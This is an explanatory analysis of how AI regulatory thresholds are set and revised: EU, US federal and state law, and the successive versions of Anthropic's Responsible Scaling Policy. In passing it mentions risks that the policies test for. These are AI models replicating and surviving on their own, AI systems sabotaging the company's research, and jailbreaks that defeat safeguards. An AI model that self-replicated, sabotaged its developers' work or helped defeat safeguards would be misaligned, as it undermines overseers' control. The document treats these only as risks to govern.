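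Supporters of a different metric point to efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning, all of which weaken the link between compute and capability. *Key concerns* describes capability tests as the best measure but accepts compute for now, because models quickly reach the top scores on benchmarks and there are no agreed standards. It proposes capability tests as an optional alternative. That option would tend to loosen the rule, since each developer could choose whichever measure exempted its model. Common standards also look distant. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament.

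Recent safety incidents add little to the argument about where to set the threshold. An open letter that Uuk summarises cites AI systems that attacked European IT systems in 2026, and the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents. But either threshold would probably cover these companies' leading models, which are likely far above both 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The letter's signatories also want the EU to be able to verify the compute that developers report, which would help at any threshold.

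A higher threshold would be easier to defend if the Commission also adopted benchmarks to identify capable models below it. Article 51(3) allows it to do both. The internal note instead prioritises a review of the threshold this year and sets aside the criteria for systemic risk. If the Commission only raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, a model between the current threshold and the new one would face the stricter duties only if the Commission designated it.

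### What "when necessary" leaves open

The law firm Pinsent Masons reads Article 51(3) as a statutory duty to update the thresholds when necessary, and the word "shall" supports this. In its guidelines, the Commission describes itself as "empowered" to adjust them, which sounds more like a choice. The difference has little practical effect as long as the Commission decides when an update is necessary. LexisNexis notes that where a law sets no date, the Commission may decide when to adopt secondary measures.

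Article 51 gives no date for a review of the compute threshold, although the Act requires the Commission to review the list of high-risk uses of AI every year and to evaluate the Act as a whole at regular intervals. Nor does Article 51 require the Commission to publish its reasons if it decides against a change. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the Commission has examined the threshold and found it adequate or hasn't finished its review.

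Article 51(3) also leaves open whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. It gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples of developments that may call for an update. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold, while governments treat cheaper computing as a reason to raise it. The stated aim that the thresholds should "reflect the state of the art" favours raising the number as the largest models grow, and does not address how much danger the public should accept.

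Article 51(3) has no safeguard against weaker protection when the Commission raises the compute threshold. The Digital Omnibus gave the Commission a different power, to limit some duties for AI in products that other EU laws already cover. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council require the Commission to ensure that the level of protection "is not reduced" when it uses that power.

If the Commission does nothing, the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP. A government could in theory sue the Commission for failing to act. Sweden won such a case in 2015, when the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to adopt criteria for chemicals that disrupt hormones. But the law in that case required the Commission to adopt the criteria by 13 December 2013. A government that sued over Article 51 would first have to prove that an update had become necessary.

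## Compute thresholds in US orders, state laws and federal bills

The US federal government has had a compute threshold for AI models in force only once, for less than fifteen months. The number, 10^26 FLOP, has lasted longer because state legislators and members of Congress copied it into their laws and bills.

### The 2023 executive order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models, how they protected them from theft and how the models performed in safety tests. The Commerce Department was to write the technical conditions. Until it did, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

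The order also covered large computing clusters. Fenwick & West's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* gives the threshold as a capacity of 10^20 operations per second and networking of 100 gigabits per second in a single data centre. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

The main threshold of 10^26 FLOP was a precaution, since Kumar and Manning count no model above it even at the end of 2024. The biological threshold was low enough to matter immediately. ESM3, a protein model that the start-up EvolutionaryScale released in June 2024, was trained with about 10^24 FLOP, ten times the limit.

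The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the conditions "and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis". The secretary had to consult other departments but could raise or lower the numbers without a vote in Congress. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have kept the 10^26 threshold for models and raised the networking threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, exempting clusters with slower connections.

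Commerce never finished that rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation ended the threshold, the reporting duty and the power to update them, and nobody had to show that 10^26 was too high or too low.

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a category of "covered frontier models". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order aims to expand voluntary oversight without requiring licensing. It therefore did not replace the reporting duty that Trump had revoked.

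### SB 1047: compute combined with cost

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a much stricter bill than the federal order, in August 2024. Its drafters tried two ways of supplementing the compute threshold, which would have shifted the bill's coverage in opposite directions over time.

An early version of SB 1047 also covered a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP if its developer expected it to match what 10^26 FLOP could achieve in 2024. *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains that this clause was meant to account for algorithmic improvements. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the clause would have reached models of about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP by 2026. It would have kept covering the same capabilities, but developers would have had to predict a model's performance before training it.

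The final version dropped this clause and added a cost test. It covered a new model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The final text required both conditions, although Fenwick & West presented them as alternatives.

Requiring both would have weakened the rule as computing became cheaper. Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate is that a run of 10^26 FLOP cost $70 million in 2024, at which rate $100 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If a dollar buys 49% more performance each year, the same sum would buy about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and 7 × 10^26 in 2028. The bill also raised the dollar figure with inflation, which would have weakened the rule slightly more.

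SB 1047 had a strong updating clause on paper. A state agency would have had to update the compute threshold by January 2027, and every year after, to cover models that posed a significant risk of critical harm. It would have done so by regulation, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. If the agency missed the deadline, the 10^26 threshold would have stayed in force.

However, the agency could not change the $100 million cost threshold. If it had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, the change would have had no effect, because a run of that size would still have cost far less than $100 million on Heim and Koessler's estimate. The agency could have loosened the rule by itself, but it would have needed the legislature to tighten it substantially.

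Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his objections was that a rule for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

### The state laws that followed

Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, a year later. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and amendments the following year brought it close to California's law.

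| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for a "large" developer | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Report on each new model; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework and report on new models |
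| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Outside evaluation | Optional | Optional |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has since enacted SB 315. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes it as similar in structure to the California and New York laws. The main difference is that Illinois requires developers to use third-party evaluators. California's legislators added such a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. New York's bill also had one at first, but the requirement met fierce opposition and was not in the signed text.

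New York also changed how it defines a large developer, but kept the 10^26 FLOP threshold. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 set a threshold of $100 million in spending on training compute, while the final version uses revenue. A laboratory that spends heavily but has almost no revenue would have been a large developer under the first definition but isn't under the second.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend "whether and how to update" the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this. It reports its recommendations to the legislature, which may ignore them. The first report is due within a month, so there is no evidence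 yet of how legislators will respond.

The department must also recommend definitions that cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" and "well-resourced" developers, which favours a higher threshold as the largest models grow. SB 1047 instead tied its updates to the risk of harm.

New York created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, make rules and publish annual reports. An agency with general rulemaking power normally cannot change a number set by statute, so the legislature would presumably have to vote again to change the 10^26 threshold.

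The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) had advised California's working group on how to keep such definitions current. It recommended a statement of the law's purpose, periodic reviews, and a body with enough information and expertise to make the updates. SB 53 provides for the reviews but leaves the updates to legislators. Anthropic accepted the threshold of 10^26 FLOP when it endorsed the bill in September 2025, calling it "an acceptable starting point" while warning that the law might miss some powerful models.

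### The FRONTIER Act's one-way threshold

Congress began work on a replacement for these state laws in 2026. In June, members circulated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its main duties fell on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that the draft could override the state laws on frontier developers.

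On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three categories. It measures revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including that of affiliated companies, which makes it harder to avoid a threshold by splitting a business.

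| Category | Threshold | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish reports on new models; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo an annual outside audit; register |
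| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed independent organisation for continuing assessment |

The lowest category has no financial test, so a start-up with no sales would have some duties as soon as it began a training run above 10^26 FLOP. But spending more would not move it up a category, because the higher categories also require revenue.

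Under section 3(f), a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, "may by regulation increase" the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. The official must review them at least every two years, decide "whether an increase is warranted" and publish the decision with its reasons. A change cannot take effect until 180 days after the final regulation is published.

Much of this is better than the EU's procedure, which has no review date for the compute threshold and no duty to explain a decision to leave it unchanged. The FRONTIER Act also gives a sensible criterion, which is that the thresholds should cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that do not, taking into account factors such as advances in algorithmic efficiency.

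But the official could only raise the threshold or leave it at 10^26 FLOP, even if that criterion called for lowering it. Suppose better algorithms allow a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP to give serious help with a biological weapon. The official might well describe the problem in the published review, but Congress would have to pass a new law to lower the threshold. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* also points out that the official couldn't lower the threshold, and expresses doubt that the office would be well prepared or have enough resources.

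An increase-only rule protects small companies from an agency that keeps widening its own reach, and it assures investors that a model below 10^26 FLOP will stay outside the law unless Congress changes it. The public consultation and 180-day delay already required for any change could secure most of these benefits without the increase-only rule. If Congress replaced "increase" with "adjust", the official could raise or lower the threshold in response to evidence.

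Developers' obligations would be easier to change. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, review them every year and update them as necessary. The agency could therefore require more of the companies already covered, but could not extend the rules to more models.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. State legislatures could no longer lower their compute thresholds for these duties.

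LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, and it seems not to have advanced by early December. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to obtain injunctions.

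### The dispute over 10^25

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommended a lower compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP for federal rules. The rules would apply only to developers that train a model above that threshold and either earn more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models, publish the results, hire independent evaluators and keep their systems secure. The government would be able to block or deter dangerous releases.

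Much of Anthropic's tenfold cut from 10^26 FLOP only offsets the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. If that compute falls threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed his order in 2023 would have taken about 5 × 10^24 by June 2026. At the slower rate that Patel and Han's results imply, it would have taken about 1.8 × 10^25. Anthropic's threshold of 10^25 lies between the two, so it is about as strict as the 2023 order's, measured by capability.

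In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had given to some congressional offices. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported. On 30 November he also argued that rich laboratories could absorb the costs of regulation more easily than smaller rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The article puts the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP at about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP of leading models.

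Sacks has a good argument against using a compute threshold alone. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, about three times as many models pass 10^25 FLOP as pass 10^26 by the end of 2026. The company-size tests in Anthropic's June proposal change the result considerably, as the examples of three hypothetical developers show. The money figures are annual.

| Developer | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's June proposal |
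|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, $40 million in revenue, $300 million in AI spending | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Research laboratory: model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, no revenue, $3 billion in AI spending | Lighter duties | Lowest category | Covered |
| Software company: model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, $2 billion in AI revenue, $800 million in AI spending | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

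The June proposal would not cover the start-up, which is the kind of company Sacks wants to protect. The lower compute threshold mainly affects businesses like the software company, which can afford a compliance department. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's federal affairs lead, described the draft bill as the June ideas translated into legislative language. If the bill keeps both size tests, then, the objection about small firms is weak.

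The objection is harder to dismiss because of the word "eventually". A successful start-up may pass $500 million in revenue, and if Congress fixes the dollar amounts, inflation and the growth of the AI industry will push more companies over them each year. A legislature could address this by indexing the amounts or reviewing them on a fixed date. Raising the compute threshold to 10^27 FLOP would also spare these companies, but it would exempt much richer companies' models too.

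A size test can miss dangerous models, because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's. Under the June proposal, the start-up in the table would have no duties even if its model could help someone make a weapon. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that features of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research or compute, should be the main trigger for regulation. Spending is a better trigger than revenue, since a laboratory can develop a very capable model before it sells anything. Under Anthropic's proposal, a company can qualify on either measure, while the higher categories of the FRONTIER Act require both.

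Other critics said the leaked bill was too weak. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) pointed out that under the bill, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Cimino promised to revise the language on state laws, a change of course reported on 20 October in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

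The critics also disputed the amount of harm that makes a risk "catastrophic". SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act set this at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Cimino said that Anthropic had taken its figures from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, agreed with critics who considered the figures too high. Lower figures would make developers assess and report more kinds of risk, even if the compute threshold stayed the same.

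In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Its five elements are risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the general pace of development. One idea is to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Legislators would have to decide how much stronger a model must be for the wait to apply, and they could not determine that from training compute or company size.

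### How long each kind of threshold lasts

The executive order was the easiest of these instruments to update, because the Commerce Department could have changed the 10^26 threshold every year on the latest evidence. It was also the easiest to lose, because the department's power to set the threshold came from an order that one president signed and another revoked.

State laws have lasted longer, despite federal opposition. According to CSIS, the Trump administration set up a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, and proposed withholding some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. SB 53 remained law, and Illinois passed its law during this campaign. A president can't repeal a state law by order, although a court can strike it down and Congress can override it. The drawback is that only a legislature can change the threshold.

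An updating clause helps only if it lets someone make the change that the evidence supports. SB 1047 would have let an agency change the compute threshold but not the cost threshold, which would probably have mattered more. SB 53 lets a department study the whole definition but not change it. The FRONTIER Act would let an official make binding changes, but only to raise the thresholds. Under all three, the old number stays in force if nobody acts.

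Federal and state updates can also affect each other. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any federal definition, where consistent with the law's purposes. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act without its limits on state law, a federal increase from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP could lead the department to recommend the same increase for California. If the act passed with those limits, California's legislature could receive a well-supported recommendation to lower the threshold but be unable to apply it to duties the federal law had preempted.

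## Anthropic's capability thresholds from 2023 to 2026

A company that writes its own thresholds can revise them without asking a legislature or a regulator. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since, including five times between February and July 2026. It keeps an unusually full record of these revisions, with the old versions online and a log of its reasons. For some revisions it also publishes a "redline", a copy that marks every change. As of May 2026, it listed no redline for versions 2.0 and 3.0, which made the largest changes.

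### The original if-then design

The policy began as a set of if-then commitments that tied each dangerous capability to a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 required stronger protections than ASL-2 against misuse and theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic described both levels in detail but chose to leave ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about such models.

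Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. An earlier company statement, which a commenter quotes in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, was milder, saying that the policy's safety levels "implicitly" required a pause.

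Anthropic hoped that the policy would push its own staff to build safeguards in time and that competitors would copy it. Anthropic (2026) counted both as successes, saying that ASL-3 had led it to develop filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

### Version 2.0: more freedom in testing

Version 2.0 (October 2024) kept the promise about adequate safeguards but gave Anthropic more freedom in how it tested for the thresholds. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a reason for each of the main changes.

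| Change | Direction | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of later improvements (previously three months) | Loosening | The shorter interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones |
| No sixfold buffer between a tested model and a threshold | Loosening | Nobody can yet predict how large the margin should be |
| A reasoned case that a model is far from the threshold, in place of tests specified in advance | Mixed | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious |
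| A model's ability to replicate and survive on its own leads to more testing and faster preparation, but no longer to ASL-3 automatically | Loosening | This ability, at the level first chosen, does not call for ASL-3 |
| New threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development | Tightening | Such AI could improve faster than the company can assess its risks |
| ASL-2 security no longer has to stop large-scale or distillation attacks | Loosening | Models at this level have not reached harmful thresholds |

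Effective compute combines growth in training compute with growth in algorithmic efficiency. If both double, effective compute rises fourfold.

The buffer was larger than the testing interval, so a model that could grow sixfold without reaching a threshold would be tested again after fourfold growth, before it reached one. Without the buffer, a model that only just passed could cross the threshold soon afterwards, and nobody would know until the next test. Anthropic later used an example in which growth was ninefold a year. At that rate, fourfold growth takes about seven and a half months.

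Anthropic also reported four lapses from its first year under the policy. It finished one round of tests three days late. It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without updating the policy's text. Some tests left out basic ways to draw out a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. In one field, the company did not design its tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

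The company judged that all four posed minimal risk, which seems plausible. But in response to three of them it also changed the rule, by lengthening the interval, clarifying the wording about the tasks, and dropping the fixed buffer. A delay of three days is poor evidence for doubling the interval, although the argument about rushed testing is better. The case for dropping the buffer is weaker still, because if tests can't show how far a model is from a threshold, that is a reason for a larger margin.

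The new treatment of replication looks more like a justified correction. Anthropic had chosen the original threshold partly to have something in place while it studied the threats, and later concluded that the ability to replicate did not need ASL-3 safeguards. Critics could still object that a duty that was once automatic now depends on the company's judgement.

In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one critic objected that under the new testing rules, employees would design tests on the fly and a chief executive with a strong incentive to release models would make the decision. Another commenter replied that version 1.0 had not fully specified its tests either, and that the chief executive could only accept or reject a report arguing that a model was below the threshold. The change looks smaller in light of this reply, but the chief executive still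 has a strong incentive to release models.

### Versions 2.1 and 2.2: a missing deadline and a narrower standard

In March 2025, version 2.1 tightened the policy by adding a threshold for AI that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the AI-research threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher level if it could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute. The split mainly clarified what "significantly advance AI development" had meant.

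Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. Instead, it promised to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, explaining that the thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels. This loosened the policy, because the old promise had required the company to define the next test before it had a model that might fail it. Eleven months later the higher levels were still largely undefined, and Anthropic gave the difficulty of meeting them as one reason to rewrite the policy.

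Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by changing a footnote. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic first had to meet the standard later that month, when it activated ASL-3 safeguards.

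The company called the revision minor. It reasoned that the weapons threat behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument is reasonable about probability, but one insider who leaked a model could also give large numbers of people an unguarded copy. The change loosened the policy, and Anthropic could have avoided suspicions about the timing by making it well before ASL-3 applied.

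### Version 3.0: company plans and industry recommendations

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy, giving three reasons. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had shown little interest in acting on AI safety. And a single company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for more capable models, since the research institute RAND described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

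Biology was Anthropic's main example of unclear test results. Claude models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) therefore splits the old promises into a table that lists, for each capability threshold, Anthropic's own plan and its recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that could help experts create novel biological weapons, Anthropic recommends industry-wide security that would probably have to withstand well-resourced attackers. For its own part, it promises to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses and to share its findings with policymakers.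 The company says that, on its own, it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations.

Anthropic still has a duty to delay, but only under conditions that depend on its competitors. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed |
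| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Suppose Anthropic and three rivals are all close to building highly capable models. Two rivals have convincing safeguards and the third reveals nothing. Anthropic has no clear lead and can't show that all its competitors are safe, so it would have no duty to delay, even if its own safeguards were inadequate. Under version 2.2, it would have had to wait until its safeguards were adequate, whatever its rivals did.

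In return, version 3.0 began requiring Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its models, its safeguards and the remaining risk. Anthropic must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it describes as ambitious but not binding. At least one outside reviewer must assess any Risk Report that covers highly capable models and omits information readers would need to judge its conclusions. Under the current text, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report if the company justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risks with those of other developers. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of its directors.

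These duties have produced useful information. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states that the first report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic has also met some of its goals early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by October 2026 it had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks, nearly three months before the target date. Anthropic assessed this success itself, by comparing the system's results with those of its public programme that rewards people for finding jailbreaks.

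### The argument over version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, defended the rewrite in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments". But Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might remove key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Karnofsky thought the old strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and preferred ambitious goals.

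Readers had good reason to think the promises were firmer than that. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post recalled that in almost every conversation, Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The commenter made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements had seemed consistent, but someone else disagreed because Karnofsky had once written a report titled *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticises the company for abandoning a commitment not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous, and asks how much Anthropic had benefited from people who relied on its promises.

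Anthropic mainly argues that if it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This is a serious argument, and the company admitted that the situation had "not yet arisen". It could have kept the duty to pause and allowed an exception once it had shown evidence that competitors made a pause pointless. Version 3.0 instead drops the general duty and restores it only when there is strong evidence about competitors. Companies keep most of that evidence secret, so the conditions may rarely be met.

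GovAI notes that the procedural commitments in version 1.0, such as appointing an officer responsible for the policy, continued through version 2.2. They continue in version 3.0 too, and the Risk Reports let outsiders learn and check more about the risks Anthropic takes. Overall, though, the revision loosened the policy, which now does less to stop the company from taking those risks.

### How the AI-research threshold changed

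The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has changed more often than any other in the policy.

| Version | When a model or the company reaches the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Lower level: AI can fully automate entry-level research. Higher level: AI can dramatically speed up effective scaling |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
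| 3.1, April 2026 | AI could replace all research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest extended rate seen without AI's help |

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic stated that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 left out that threshold. A separate row of the new table calls for an argument that AI systems will not sabotage the company's work, which covers much of what the old threshold required. Still, the change removed a threshold that the company might soon have had to admit reaching.

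Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) explains that doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. For example, if training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, it grows 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year. Growth of 18 times, which is twice the normal multiple, would be well short of the threshold.

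Progress can also speed up without any help from AI. In the example, if a company bought enough chips to increase its compute ninefold instead of threefold, while algorithms improved as usual, effective compute would grow 27-fold and progress would be one and a half times as fast (9^1.5 = 27). The policy therefore also requires that the automation of research plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling.

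Anthropic described the April revision, version 3.1, as a clarification. The February wording could be read as referring to a doubling of researchers' productivity, but the company said it had always meant a doubling of progress itself. Compared with the productivity reading, the revised threshold is harder to reach, because doubling the work that goes into research does not necessarily double the results. But the revision also tightened the policy by adding the replacement of all research staff as an alternative trigger, and by counting a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. Anthropic wrote in the log on its website that the revision did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the policy's own changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold.

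The July revision loosened the threshold. Suppose effective compute grew at most ninefold a year before AI helped with research. Other sources of progress then dry up, so that growth would fall to threefold a year without AI, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. Under the April wording this would count as double the rate, because two years of threefold growth (3 × 3 = 9) would happen in one. Under the July wording, growth would have to reach 81-fold (9 × 9) to be double the fastest earlier rate. The July text also requires that the trend "seems likely" to lead to even greater acceleration, where the April text required only that it could.

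Anthropic explains that the threshold should capture the start of rapid self-improvement. If AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may stay steady. This reasoning is sound if rapid acceleration is the only danger. But in the example, AI would be responsible for half of all progress, and people at the company might already struggle to understand and check the research. The July wording would require no additional safeguards in that situation.

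### Other changes in versions 3.2 to 3.4

Version 3.2, of April 2026, tightened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz notes that the Trust did not request such a review of the August 2026 report, and thinks it should do so next time.

In May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3, saying the change would "better track the threat model of concern". The old threshold referred to significant help with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The new one is stricter in that it includes weapons with effects comparable to those of COVID-19. But it is looser about the help a model must give, which now has to replace scarce world-leading specialists so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy a weapon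 without them. Anthropic sensibly measures the need for specialists against a world with only the AI models of 2023. Otherwise the threshold could drift as people came to take the help of newer models for granted.

Anthropic had promised to show the full text of its Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. Version 3.4 promises this to at least 200 employees instead, because the company is growing and some of the information is very sensitive. The concern about leaks is fair, but the policy relies on employees to object if the public version hides too much, and fewer of them can now compare it with the full text. The revision also requires Anthropic to disclose when it has removed material from a report, which it had already done in its previous report.

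### How Anthropic declared the threshold met

The August Risk Report assessed models as of 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic reported an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR saw a private version and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean growth of about 76-fold a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2.

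METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned toward thinking they had not. Anthropic's report said that AI had been key to sustaining the faster trend, which is the kind of contribution that the July wording discounts. Whether the April wording would have given a different answer depends on how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

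*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR also spent about eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself was responsible for much of the change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. In the policy's example, those factors correspond to 17-fold and 729-fold growth a year. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold already looked crossed.

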